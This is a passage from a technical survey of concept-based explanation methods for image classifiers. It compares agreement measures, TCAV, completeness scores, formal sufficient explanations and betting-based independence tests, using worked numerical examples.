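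The table compares these concepts with stripes. The expected score, E[ŷ]E[c], is the average the analyst would get by randomly shuffling the concept labels among the images.

| Concept | Predicted zebras with it | Other images with it | Symmetric measure | Expected score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 90 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Hooves | 100 | 150 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
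| Bicycle | 0 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.78 | −0.03 |

The bicycle's score is at chance level, while stripes and hooves each score 0.30 above chance. The last column gives the ordinary correlation coefficient between predictions and labels, which ranks the bicycle last.

The same problem is familiar from evaluating classifiers, where the analyst compares predicted classes with true ones. The symmetric measure is twice the accuracy (the share of agreements) minus 1. In *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022) set out criteria for such measures and checked which of the common ones meet them. They consider a constant baseline perhaps the most important of the less obvious criteria. It requires randomly shuffled labels to have the same expected score however many are positive. Accuracy does not meet this criterion, as the expected scores in the table show.

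Linearity and recursivity together rule out any useful score with a constant baseline, whatever the choice of s. When predictions and labels are unrelated, the share of images in each cell is its row's share times its column's share. If the model calls nearly every image a zebra and nearly every image is striped, almost all images are in one cell, and M is close to the value of s for that cell. The same argument works for the other three cells. A constant baseline would therefore force all four values of s to be equal, and M would be the same for every model and every concept.

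Gösgens and colleagues proved a related result, that no measure can have a constant baseline, behave like a distance, and be monotone (meaning that resolving a disagreement always raises the score). They advise users who don't need a distance to choose from a family of measures containing the correlation coefficient. Using this coefficient for concept scores means giving up linearity, because its formula includes totals for the whole set. This seems a small loss in a global audit, where nobody needs to know what a single photograph contributed.

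The choice of measure also affects practical decisions. Gösgens and colleagues compared six versions of a rain-forecasting model and found that accuracy and the correlation coefficient ranked two versions differently in 44% of comparisons. It is dry much of the time, so a forecaster can often be right by predicting no rain.

However, *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) treats a constant baseline as a structural property, which may help with interpretation but does not come from the user's problem. It argues for choosing a measure by starting from that problem. An auditor who wants to know how often the model will mistake a striped object for a zebra needs the concept-conditioned measure, whatever its baseline.

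### Sanity checks for the choice of measure

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), compares 18 ways to score how well an explanation fits a single neuron, including these measures. Such an explanation is usually a short description, such as "pets", of the inputs that activate the neuron. Their framework covers any number computed from the input, including a classifier's prediction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the class-conditioned measure is what they call recall, the concept-conditioned measure is precision and the symmetric measure is accuracy.

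The first example is a neuron that activates only on dogs and cats. Recall gives the description "animal" a perfect score because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal. Precision gives "dog" a perfect score because every dog activates the neuron. Neither metric can single out "pet", the correct description.

Their two sanity checks generalise this example. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the positive concept labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A reliable measure should fall in both cases. Applied to the zebra table, the tests give these average results:

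| Measure | Original labels | Half deleted | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Class-conditioned | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.84 |
| Concept-conditioned | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.39 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Doubling the labels raises the class-conditioned measure, because a few of the ten unstriped zebras now count as striped. Deleting half the labels doesn't change the concept-conditioned measure, because the images that lose their label are as likely to be predicted zebras as those that keep it.

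Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on neurons and similar units from vision and language models in eight settings. They counted how often each measure fell by more than 0.001. To pass a test, a measure had to fall by that much for over 90% of the units. Recall fell for 99% of units when labels were deleted but for none when labels were added. Precision fell for 46% of units after deletion and nearly 100% after addition. Accuracy failed both tests, falling for 24% after deletion and 70% after addition. Only five measures passed clearly, including correlation and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

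Accuracy does badly because most concepts are rare. If a concept matches a neuron perfectly and appears in a share γ of the inputs, accuracy falls by γ/2 when half the labels disappear and by γ when their number doubles. For a concept found in one image in a thousand, these drops are 0.0005 and 0.001. The F1 score falls by a third in both tests, however rare the concept is. In the zebra example, the symmetric measure's drop from 0.86 to 0.83 is easy to see because 15% of the images are striped, but it would almost vanish for a rarer concept.

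Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons whose correct description they knew, mostly output neurons for a particular class. They rated each measure on how well it scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by the F1 score at 0.81, precision at 0.80, accuracy at 0.72 and recall at 0.67. Correlation had some advantage because it used the neurons' exact activations, while the other four used only whether an activation was high. An auditor whose interface returns only a label would lose that advantage.

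These results make correlation a better default than the symmetric measure for ranking concepts. They are a weaker objection to the conditional measures, because a concept explanation has a different aim from a neuron description. The concept that best fits a zebra classifier is "zebra", which would explain nothing. "Stripes" is useful because it is broader than the class, so a measure that penalises breadth can hide what the auditor is looking for. Insensitivity to missing labels can also be an advantage, since the concept-conditioned measure is still correct on average if a labeller overlooks half the stripes at random. Oikarinen and colleagues make a similar point about images generated from a text prompt, where nobody has labelled the concept in the other images.

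### A model that depends only on grass

All of these measures describe how often predictions and labels occur together. Feng and colleagues present M as a measure of a concept's influence on predictions, which is a stronger claim.

Suppose a model predicts "farm" exactly when a photograph contains grass, and nothing else affects its output. An analyst tests the concept "cow" on 1,000 photographs: 450 with both grass and a cow, 50 with only grass, 50 with only a cow and 450 with neither. The "cow" labels agree with the predictions on 90% of the photographs. The symmetric measure is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although removing every cow would not change any prediction.

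The class-conditioned measure is (450 − 50)/500 = 0.8. The concept-conditioned measure and the correlation are also 0.8, so correcting for chance doesn't help. The association between cows and the predictions is real, but it arises because cows tend to stand on grass in the photographs, not because the model uses cows.

An auditor who also tested "grass" would get a score of 1 and might guess the truth. But the auditor would have to think of testing grass and have good labels for it. If a labeller got 10% of the grass labels wrong at random, "grass" would score 0.8, the same as the other concept.

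The opposite error is also possible. In the earlier example of a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of concepts is present, every concept has a symmetric measure of 0, even though the output depends on all of them.

No choice of s can correct these errors, because M depends only on the table of predictions and labels for one concept, and a model that used cows could produce the same table. The auditor needs more information, such as the result of a conditional test, which checks whether predictions still vary with cows among photographs with the same grass label. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate a concept further, but it does not show that the model uses that concept.

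### Applications to labelled photographs

Feng and colleagues tried their measures on a-Pascal, the expert-labelled dataset mentioned earlier, which has 6,340 training and 6,355 test photographs in 20 classes. They also calculated the same measures with the true class in place of the prediction. This baseline shows how strongly class and concept are associated in the photographs themselves. In the farm example, it could have shown that most of the 0.8 for "cow" came from the data.

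The first application compared a random forest with a logistic regression. The two models differed on cats, as described earlier. The forest was also more likely than the regression to predict "chair" for photographs that showed leather, and this did not match the true classes. The paper interprets such differences as differences in the weight that each model gives to a concept.

The scores don't justify that interpretation. The photographs and their concept labels were the same for both models, so the scores can differ only because the models classified some photographs differently. A forest that misclassified some leather sofas as chairs would produce this pattern whether the leather or the shape caused the error. The comparison does show which kinds of photograph each model gets wrong, which can help someone choose between two equally accurate models.

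Next, Feng and colleagues compared two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 image classifier with each for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), and set the learning rates outside the last layer so low that little outside that layer could change. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reached a test accuracy of 58.46%, and AdamW reached 60.26%. Among the photographs that the AdamW network classified as motorbikes, "leg" was too common and "engine" too rare compared with the true motorbikes. The photographs that the SGD network classified as motorbikes matched the true ones more closely. They conclude that SGD suits this task better.

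The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only one network per optimiser and a chart for one of the 20 classes. The preferred optimiser was also less accurate overall. At 60% accuracy, many predictions are wrong, so the surplus of legs may only mean that the AdamW network labelled more people or animals as motorbikes. Such errors are worth knowing about, but they are weak evidence about optimisers in general.

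In the third application, Feng and colleagues went further and used the scores to change a model. CLIP is a vision-language model that turns images and texts into vectors. It classifies a photograph by comparing its vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a bottle" and choosing the closest. On a-Pascal, CLIP had an accuracy of 78.2% and an F1 score of 0.680, here measured against the true classes. The class-conditioned measure showed that for ten classes, the photographs CLIP selected contained human or animal body parts more often than they should. For instance, many of the photographs it classified as bottles contained heads, ears and torsos.

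They corrected this by editing the text vectors. They averaged the vectors for 13 body-related concepts, multiplied the average by 0.1, and subtracted the result from each of the ten class vectors. They chose the factor of 0.1 by trial and error on the training data. The F1 score rose to 0.704, and body parts became less common among the predicted bottles.

They also learned a separate factor for each class from a few labelled examples. The F1 score improved every time, but accuracy did not.

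| Examples per class | F1 score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 0.680 | 78.2% |
| 1 | 0.700 | 76.4% |
| 2 | 0.690 | 78.0% |
| 4 | 0.700 | 77.6% |
| 8 | 0.699 | 78.5% |
| 16 | 0.700 | 78.4% |

With eight or 16 examples, the gain in accuracy was about one standard deviation across runs, so it could be chance. The gain in the F1 score is more convincing. It shows that the class-conditioned measure can identify a group of errors that a simple edit reduces, and an auditor could find the same errors in a model that only returns labels. It doesn't establish that heads caused CLIP to predict "bottle", because subtracting "head" from the vector for "bottle" makes photographs of people less likely to be classified as bottles, whatever caused the original mistakes. A control that subtracted 13 unrelated concepts would have shown whether the choice of concepts mattered.

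All these results used expert labels. In the earlier test of labels from the captioning model BLIP-2, 74% of labels were correct at an intermediate threshold of more than three "yes" answers, and the model detected 85% of the concepts present. At the strictest threshold, 19% of labels were wrong. If these errors were random, they would reduce a symmetric measure of 0.86 to 0.53. Otherwise, they would affect rare and common concepts differently. The experiment tested only the labels, so it does not show how much the concept scores would have changed.

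Another difficulty is that the questions put to BLIP-2 named the class, as in "Does the cat in the picture have a tail?" An auditor with unlabelled photographs would have to fill in the audited model's prediction, so the concept label would depend on the model under audit. If that model misclassified a dog as a cat, BLIP-2 would be asked about a cat that isn't in the photograph.

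## Necessary and sufficient concepts: how the axiomatic scores relate to TCAV and completeness

In the table of 1,000 images, 90% of the predicted zebras are striped (the class-conditioned measure), and the model predicts "zebra" for 60% of the striped images (the concept-conditioned measure). Feng and colleagues take the 90% as a measure of how necessary stripes are for the prediction, and the 60% as a measure of how sufficient they are. They also claim that TCAV measures necessity and that the completeness score measures sufficiency. If so, an auditor could get much the same information from a black-box model by counting images in this way.

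Stripes are logically necessary for a "zebra" prediction if the model never makes that prediction without them, and logically sufficient if it always makes it when they are present. Neither condition holds here, because the model predicts "zebra" for ten unstriped images and does not predict it for 60 striped ones. The two percentages replace these strict conditions with frequencies, which *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) describes as the fraction of contexts in which each condition holds.

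### A check on cats and wolves

Feng and colleagues first checked that their measures distinguish the two directions. They used a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include 13 members of the cat family, Felidae. They computed the class-conditioned measure for the concepts "Felidae" and "wolf" on predictions of one kind of cat, such as "Persian cat" or "cheetah". Being a felid is necessary for being a cheetah, so they expected a high score for "Felidae" and a low one for "wolf".

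They then reversed the roles, making "Felidae" the prediction and the individual kinds of cat the concepts. The prediction counted as positive whenever the network chose any of the 13 classes. Being a cheetah is sufficient for being a felid, so the concept-conditioned measure should be high. With "wolf" as the prediction, it should be low. The network's scores followed this pattern in both cases.

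Any reasonably accurate classifier would pass this test, because every cheetah is a felid. The experiment also used neither TCAV nor the completeness score, so the evidence linking the axiomatic scores to them comes from two theorems.

### Completeness as the accuracy of a best guess

Theorem 4.1 covers a yes/no model and a single yes/no concept. Feng and colleagues replace the true class in the completeness score with the model's own prediction, which removes the weakness noted earlier. Let S be the best accuracy with which a decoder can recover ŷ(x) from c(x) alone. The theorem states that

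S = ½ + ½ Σ_ℓ |E[ŷ(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| × P(c(x) = ℓ),

where ℓ takes the values +1 and −1. The proof has three steps:

1. The decoder sees only the concept label, so it has to give the same answer for all striped images, and likewise for all unstriped ones. If the model predicts "zebra" for a share q of a group, the best answer is the more common prediction, which is right for a share max(q, 1 − q).
2. The average prediction in the group is m = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. The larger of q and 1 − q is therefore (1 + |m|)/2.
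3. Weighting each group's accuracy by the group's share of the population and adding the two gives the formula, because the weights add up to 1.

In the table, the best guess for the 150 striped images is "zebra", which is right 90 times. For the 850 unstriped images it is "not zebra", which is right 840 times. That makes 930 correct guesses out of 1,000, so S = 0.93. The average predictions are 0.20 for the striped images and −830/850 ≈ −0.976 for the unstriped ones, so the formula also gives ½ + ½(0.20 × 0.15 + 0.976 × 0.85) = ½ + ½(0.03 + 0.83) = 0.93.

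With random guessing at 0.5, the completeness score is (0.93 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.86, even though the concept-conditioned measure is only 0.20. The unstriped images contribute 0.83 of the 0.86, because the absence of stripes nearly always means "not zebra", and the striped images add little.

The absolute values also remove the direction of the relationship. If the model reversed every prediction, S would still be 0.93, although the striped images would now be *less* likely than not to count as zebras. The effect is visible without reversing anything in the other two concepts from the previous section:

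| Concept | Class-conditioned | Concept-conditioned | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Hooves | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Bicycle | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.90 |

Hooves and bicycles have opposite class-conditioned scores but the same S. For both, the best guess is "not zebra" whatever the label, and a decoder with no concept would also be right 90% of the time. If the baseline were that 90% instead of 50%, stripes would have a completeness score of (0.93 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = 0.30 and the others would have 0.

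Theorem 4.1 is therefore correct, but it shows that completeness combines two concept-conditioned averages, one for images with the concept and one for images without it. This fits the aim of Yeh and colleagues, who wanted concept values to be a "sufficient statistic", meaning that they contain all the information needed to recover the prediction. A concept can be sufficient in this sense if its presence rules the class out.

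The counting argument extends to several yes/no concepts, with one group for each combination of labels. But ten concepts have 1,024 combinations, and a combination that occurs only once in the data trivially predicts its image perfectly. Yeh and colleagues also use graded values for many parts of each image, so their score still requires a trained decoder.

### TCAV at the last layer

Theorem 4.2 links the class-conditioned measure to TCAV under several conditions. The layer r is the last hidden layer, and every embedding r(x), the vector of activations in that layer, has length 1. The model predicts the class when w · r(x) exceeds a threshold t, where the weight vector w also has length 1. The concept value is c(x) = r(x) · v, where v is the CAV.

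At this layer, as noted earlier, the sensitivity is w · v for every image. Feng and colleagues average the sensitivities instead of counting the positive ones, so their averaged TCAV is also w · v. According to the theorem, it differs from E[c(x) | ŷ(x) = 1] by less than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if t is at least 1 − ε²/8 and the analyst has at least 2 ln(1/δ)/ε² examples. The proof goes as follows:

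1. For any image that the model assigns to the class, w · r(x) is greater than 1 − ε²/8.
2. Both vectors have length 1, so the squared distance between them is 2 − 2w · r(x), which is less than ε²/4. The distance is therefore less than ε/2.
3. The concept value and the sensitivity differ by (r(x) − w) · v. Since v has length 1, this is no larger than the distance between r(x) and w (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so it is also less than ε/2.
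4. The average concept value in a sample from the class is thus within ε/2 of w · v.
5. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one, puts the sample average within ε/2 of E[c(x) | ŷ(x) = 1]. Adding the two gaps gives a total below ε.

The stated sample size is too small for the last step. The inequality, as Feng and colleagues quote it, bounds the probability of a gap larger than s by exp(−ns²/2), where n is the number of examples. Setting s = ε/2 and requiring the bound to be at most δ gives n ≥ 8 ln(1/δ)/ε², four times the stated number. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,400 examples instead of 600. The standard inequality for gaps in either direction also has a factor of 2 in front of the exponential, which raises the number to about 2,950.

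This slip is harmless because the theorem does not need a sample. Step 3 holds for every image in the class, so it holds for the average over the whole class, and w · v is computed directly from the weights. Step 3 can then use the entire allowance of ε, which relaxes the threshold to 1 − ε²/2. Sample size matters only when an analyst estimates the class-conditioned measure from data.

### How far the equivalence reaches

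The threshold is a much more serious restriction. For ε = 0.1 it is 0.99875, so the model may assign an image to the class only if its embedding is within 2.9 degrees of w. The relaxed version allows 5.7 degrees. An ordinary linear classifier with a threshold of 0 accepts any embedding within 90 degrees.

Even training that targets these angles does not make them that small. *ArcFace* (2018), a method for training face-recognition networks, left an average of 14.29 degrees between a class's weight vector and the centre of its embeddings. A more conventional training objective left 44.26 degrees. The embeddings of individual images also scatter around the centre. If a model accepted embeddings up to these angles from w, even the relaxed theorem would only guarantee errors below 0.25 and 0.75 respectively, on a scale from −1 to +1.

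With a looser threshold, the two scores can differ. Suppose w = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and t = 0.6, and every predicted zebra has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Each image has a concept value of 0.6, so the class-conditioned measure is also 0.6. But w · v = 0, so moving along the striped direction does not change the output. The TCAV sensitivity is correctly zero, even though the concept is present in every predicted zebra. Like the cows in the farm photographs, the stripes accompany the prediction without affecting it. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring all embeddings in the class to be almost identical to w.

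Theorem 4.2 also does not cover the ordinary TCAV score. If w · v is 0.02, that score is 1, while the averaged version is 0.02. In the theorem, c(x) is a projection of the model's own embedding, which is not the kind of concept label that a black-box auditor has. For example, a person might label a photograph +1 for stripes when r(x) · v is only 0.3.

The claim that TCAV measures necessity is therefore too broad. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) hold instead that sensitivity scores such as TCAV cannot show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient. This is the better default because necessity concerns what happens when the concept is absent altogether, and a gradient only describes the effect of a small change to the activations.

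### Sufficiency as a guarantee

A frequency of 100% is still weaker than logical sufficiency. A model might predict "zebra" for all the striped images in a dataset and reject the first striped shirt it receives afterwards. Research on formal explanations instead looks for a part of the input, or of the model's internal representation, that fixes the prediction whatever the rest may be. (Causal versions of sufficiency, such as the one in *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), again use probabilities, but of what happens when someone keeps or removes part of the input.)

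Such a guarantee is not always available. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler et al., 2026) defines an explanation as sufficient if every input that contains it gets the same prediction. The word "great" cannot be a sufficient explanation for a positive review, because "not great" also contains it. In nine of the paper's ten datasets of molecules, proteins, peptides and texts, at least one complete example was part of another with a different label. No classifier that fits those labels can have a sufficient explanation for every prediction.

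The problem disappears when all inputs have the same fixed list of features, since the complete list always determines the prediction. This holds for the activations of a layer but not for a list of human concept labels, because two photographs can have the same labels for stripes, hooves and mane and still get different predictions.

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show that an explanation can look convincing without guaranteeing the prediction. They studied networks that classify a picture by its similarity to learned prototypes, which are parts of training images. In their example, a network recognises a royal penguin mainly by its beak, which has a similarity score of 8. Another picture has the same beak score but higher scores for two emperor penguin features, and the network classifies it as an emperor. The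 explanation "It has a royal penguin's beak" applies equally to both pictures.

These networks usually show users a fixed number of top prototypes, such as ten. Soria and colleagues found that a guarantee required more than ten on average on six of seven image datasets. In a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the average was 217 for correctly classified photographs and 352 for misclassified ones, so a large explanation may be a useful warning of an error.

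### OPTIMUS-Prime

*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) extends such guarantees to networks without prototypes. Its method searches for a prime implicant, which in logic is a set of conditions that guarantees a result but would no longer do so if any condition were dropped. Here the conditions are the activations of individual units in the last hidden layer.

The method compares the predicted class with each rival. For a zebra photograph and the rival "horse", the margin is the zebra logit minus the horse logit. Because the final layer is linear, each unit contributes its activation times the difference between its two weights. The method fixes some units at their actual values and lets the others take any value from 0 to 1. The margin is smallest when each free unit that favours "zebra" is 0 and each free unit that favours "horse" is 1. If the smallest margin is positive for every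 rival, the fixed units guarantee the prediction.

Take three units with activations 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and weight differences 3, 2 and −2, and suppose that the biases cancel.

| Fixed units | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 4.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.7 | 1.6 | −2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0 | −2 | 0.7 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.6 | −2 | −0.4 |
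| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

OPTIMUS-Prime starts with all units fixed and frees them one at a time, as long as every worst-case margin stays positive. If it frees unit 3 and then unit 2, it ends with unit 1 alone. If it frees unit 1 first, it has to keep both of the others. Both results are minimal in that no unit can be dropped, but they share no units and only the first is the smallest possible. Unit 3 appears in the larger explanation even though it is almost inactive, because the guarantee depends on it staying inactive.

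The method requires the activations, the final layer's weights and a known range for every unit. Most unmodified networks don't meet the range requirement, because ReLU activations have no upper limit and a free unit that raises a rival class's score could overturn any margin. Hoarau and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own network on photographs of cats, dogs and birds, with a sigmoid function that keeps every activation between 0 and 1. For other networks, they suggest estimating the range from samples, which makes the guarantee statistical.

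They compared three orders for freeing units on image embeddings with 512 units and three classes:

| Order | Units kept (average) | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the smallest margin as large as possible | 354 | 331 ms |
| Free the units that contribute least first | 372 | 6 ms |
| Follow the units' numbering | 434 | 5 ms |

Even the best order kept 69% of the units. One likely reason is that the guarantee covers every combination of activations between 0 and 1, including many that no photograph could produce. Hoarau and colleagues observed that several units often represent the same thing. Such units rise and fall together in real photographs, but the guarantee must also hold when they vary independently.

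The "concepts" in these explanations are units, which people need not be able to understand. To make the explanations readable, OPTIMUS-Prime traces the selected units back to the pixels and draws a heatmap. The guarantee covers the units' activations, not the highlighted pixels, so changing the rest of the picture could still alter those activations and the prediction. Hoarau and colleagues also mark whatever falls outside the explanation as unnecessary. This can mislead, because unit 1 in the example contributes most to the margin but is outside one of the two explanations.

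### Guarantees about named concepts

Canizales and colleagues apply the same logic to concepts that people can name. They derive a vector for each concept from CLIP's text encoder and translate the network's embeddings into CLIP's space and back. This lets them erase concepts from an embedding and run the last part of the network on the result. A sufficient set is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are erased, and a necessary set is a minimal set that changes the prediction when erased.

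Vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts have too many combinations to test them all. The method therefore assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class, so one run of the network is enough to test each candidate set. The experiments support this assumption but do not prove it. A concept that favours a rival class, like unit 3 above, could violate it.

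The resulting explanations were much shorter than those of OPTIMUS-Prime. In the four cases the paper presents in detail, such as photographs that a network correctly classified as cars, ten or fewer explanations covered all the images. Sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than larger sets.

The difference probably comes from a weaker requirement. A concept outside the set can only be erased, whereas a free unit in OPTIMUS-Prime can take any value. One of the three erasure methods also keeps the part of the embedding that no concept in the vocabulary describes. Under that method, "harbour" can be sufficient for "ship" only together with that part.

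Naming the concepts does not guarantee sensible explanations either. For satellite images that CLIP correctly classified as annual crops, two of the five most widely applicable explanations were "fairy" and "coal". Either CLIP has learned odd associations, or the vectors do not represent the concepts they are named after.

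## Testing whether a prediction depends on a concept

Few lists of concepts can guarantee a prediction, but an auditor can still test whether the model's output is statistically related to a concept, and whether the relation remains once the other concepts are known. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) define a concept's importance this way and test for it with a limited risk of false alarms.

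### What the tests try to refute

Each test tries to refute a null hypothesis, which claims that the concept is unimportant. Let f(x) be the model's output for one class, cⱼ(x) the value of concept j, and c₋ⱼ(x) the values of all the other concepts on the auditor's list. With ⊥ for "is independent of", the null hypotheses are:

- Global: f(x) ⊥ cⱼ(x). Over the whole population, the concept carries no information about the output.
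- Global conditional: f(x) ⊥ cⱼ(x) | c₋ⱼ(x). Among inputs that agree on the other concepts, concept j carries no information about the output.
- Local conditional: for one input and a set S of other concepts, g(h_S) and g(h_S∪{j}) have the same distribution. Here h_S is the activation vector of a random input that matches the given one on the concepts in S, and h_S∪{j} comes from an input that matches it on concept j as well.

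In the earlier farm example, the model that depends only on grass predicts "farm" for 90% of the photographs with a cow and 10% of those without, so the global hypothesis is false for "cow". But within both the photographs with grass and those without, the prediction is the same whether or not there is a cow. The global conditional hypothesis is therefore true for "cow" and false for "grass".

This distinction requires accurate labels for grass. If a labeller gets 10% wrong at random, the model predicts "farm" for 99% of the photographs labelled "grass" that show a cow, but for only 50% of those without one. "Cow" then counts as important given "grass", because the presence of a cow helps show which grass labels are wrong.

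The local version of the test can give odd results. Suppose the model correctly classifies a photograph of a cow on a beach as not showing a farm. If S is empty, the test compares photographs with cows, 90% of which the model classifies as farms, with all photographs, 50% of which it classifies as farms, so "cow" is important for the beach photograph. If S contains "grass", both groups consist of photographs without grass, the model classifies none of them as farms, and "cow" is unimportant. The result depends on S, and it concerns photographs that resemble the beach photograph.

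Neither conditional independence nor ordinary independence implies the other, although Teneggi and Sulam describe conditional independence as the stronger condition. For the earlier model that outputs 1 when an odd number of concepts are present, the global hypothesis is true for every concept, but the global conditional hypothesis is false.

They also prove that independence is not equivalent to a TCAV sensitivity of zero, even for a linear classifier. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and points in a random direction. Let the output be the first coordinate and the concept be the second. The two directions are at right angles, so the sensitivity is zero. But if the first coordinate is 0.9, the second cannot exceed 0.44, so the output and the concept are dependent.

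### Betting against independence

The tests work like a series of bets. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and wagers in each round that the null hypothesis is false. For the global hypothesis, a round has four steps:

1. Take two new photographs with outputs y₁ and y₂ and concept values c₁ and c₂. Swap the concept values to get the pairs (y₁, c₂) and (y₂, c₁). Under the null hypothesis, the swapped pairs are as likely as the real ones.
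2. Score all four pairs with a function ρ, which is high for pairs that were more common in earlier rounds than independence would predict.
3. Compute the payoff κ = tanh[ρ(y₁, c₁) + ρ(y₂, c₂) − ρ(y₁, c₂) − ρ(y₂, c₁)]. The function tanh keeps it between −1 and 1.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + vκ, where v is the share of wealth that the bettor staked before the photographs came up.

The function ρ uses a kernel k, which measures how similar two values are:

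ρ(y, c) = mean[k(yᵢ, y) k(cᵢ, c)] − mean[k(yᵢ, y)] × mean[k(cᵢ, c)]

Each mean is an average over the earlier photographs. This formula comes from the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions. Here, these are the distribution of the real pairs and the distribution of pairs one would expect under independence.

For yes/no values, let k be 1 if two values are equal and 0 otherwise. In the farm photographs, "farm" and "cow" occur together 45% of the time, while independence would predict 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so ρ is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 for this pair. It is also 0.20 for "not farm" without a cow, and −0.20 for the two mixed pairs. If a round produces a farm with a cow and a non-farm without one, which happens 40.5% of the time, the payoff is tanh(0.8) ≈ 0.66. If it produces a farm without a cow and a non-farm with one, which happens only 0.5% of the time, the payoff is −0.66.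 In all other rounds the swap changes nothing and the payoff is 0.

If the bettor stakes everything each round and has already learned ρ, wealth grows by a typical factor of about 1.2 per round. Growth of exactly 1.2 per round multiplies wealth by 18.5 after 16 rounds and by 22.2 after 17.

The test rejects the null hypothesis when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm. For α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, which the bettor reaches in round 17. If the null hypothesis is true, gains and losses of the same size are equally likely, and no way of choosing v can raise the expected wealth above 1. A bettor who reached 20 more than 5% of the time and stopped there would have an expected wealth above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. This 5% limit is an instance of Ville's inequality and covers all rounds together, so the auditor can check the wealth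 after every round and stop as soon as it reaches the threshold.

The test for the global conditional hypothesis replaces a photograph's value for concept j with a random draw from its distribution given the other concepts, instead of swapping values between photographs. In a photograph with grass, it would draw "cow" 90% of the time, as often as cows appear in such photographs, so betting on "cow" gives no advantage. The local test compares outputs for random inputs that match on S with outputs for random inputs that match on both S and concept j.

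### Rejection times and false discoveries

Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts as more important the faster their tests reject the null hypothesis. They note that p-values would not support such a ranking, because two concepts can be equally significant but differ greatly in strength. They leave open whether rejection times have any guarantee of their own.

Testing many concepts produces more false alarms, so the procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of unimportant concepts among those declared important. With 20 concepts and α = 0.05, one concept must reach a wealth of 20/0.05 = 400, a second must reach 200, a third 133, and so on down to 20. At a growth factor of 1.2, reaching 400 takes 33 rounds, while reaching 20 takes 17.

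The procedure's guarantee has a small gap. Suppose one concept's wealth reaches 200 in round 30 and then falls to zero, while another's reaches 400 in round 33. The procedure accepts both concepts and dates the first one's acceptance to round 30, although no concept had reached 400 by then. The theorem behind the guarantee applies to wealth at a stopping point chosen without knowledge of later rounds, so it doesn't strictly cover this case. Comparing every concept's wealth after a preset number of rounds would avoid the problem.

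### Experiments

In 2024, Teneggi and Sulam first ran the tests on artificial data for which they knew the correct answers. When they computed the output from three random numbers, the tests kept false alarms at the intended level and took longer to detect weaker dependence. With a linear kernel, the conditional test never rejected the hypothesis of independence, however strong the dependence, but it worked with a Gaussian kernel, which falls smoothly as two values move apart.

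They then trained a ResNet-18 that counted coloured digits in artificial images with over 99% accuracy, and used the tests to explain its count of red threes. The number of red threes in an image depended on the numbers of green fives and orange threes, and on blue zeros only through the green fives. The tests recovered this structure, with blue zeros unimportant given the other digits and green fives important only in images with orange threes. With only 100 images, however, the conditional test ranked the irrelevant blue twos above the green fives.

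For comparison, they ran the saliency method Grad-CAM, which highlighted only the red threes. They consider this potentially misleading because it hides the dependence on green fives. But a network that counts so accurately is probably counting the red threes themselves, as the saliency map suggests. Green fives predict the count because of how the images were made, much as cows predict "farm".

The experiments on real photographs tested CLIP and seven other vision-language models. Most of these experiments measured a concept by comparing the model's own embedding of the photograph with its vector for the concept's name, which requires access to activations. Concept labels from another source would make the global tests fully model-agnostic.

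One experiment covered ten animal species and 20 attributes for each, ten that the species has and ten that it lacks. Each method chose the ten most important attributes. The table compares the tests with a sparse linear model that predicts the class from the concepts. Agreement is a rank correlation between the results for different vision-language models.

| Method | F1 score against the labels | Agreement between models |
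|---|---|---|
| Global test | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Global conditional test | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Linear model | 0.53 | 0.36 |

Choosing ten of the 20 attributes at random would give an average F1 score of 0.5, so the conditional test and the linear model scored barely better than chance. The labels also describe what an animal looks like rather than what the model uses. Bai and colleagues' test on birds has the same weakness. Agreement between models is not evidence of faithfulness either, because different models may rely on different concepts.

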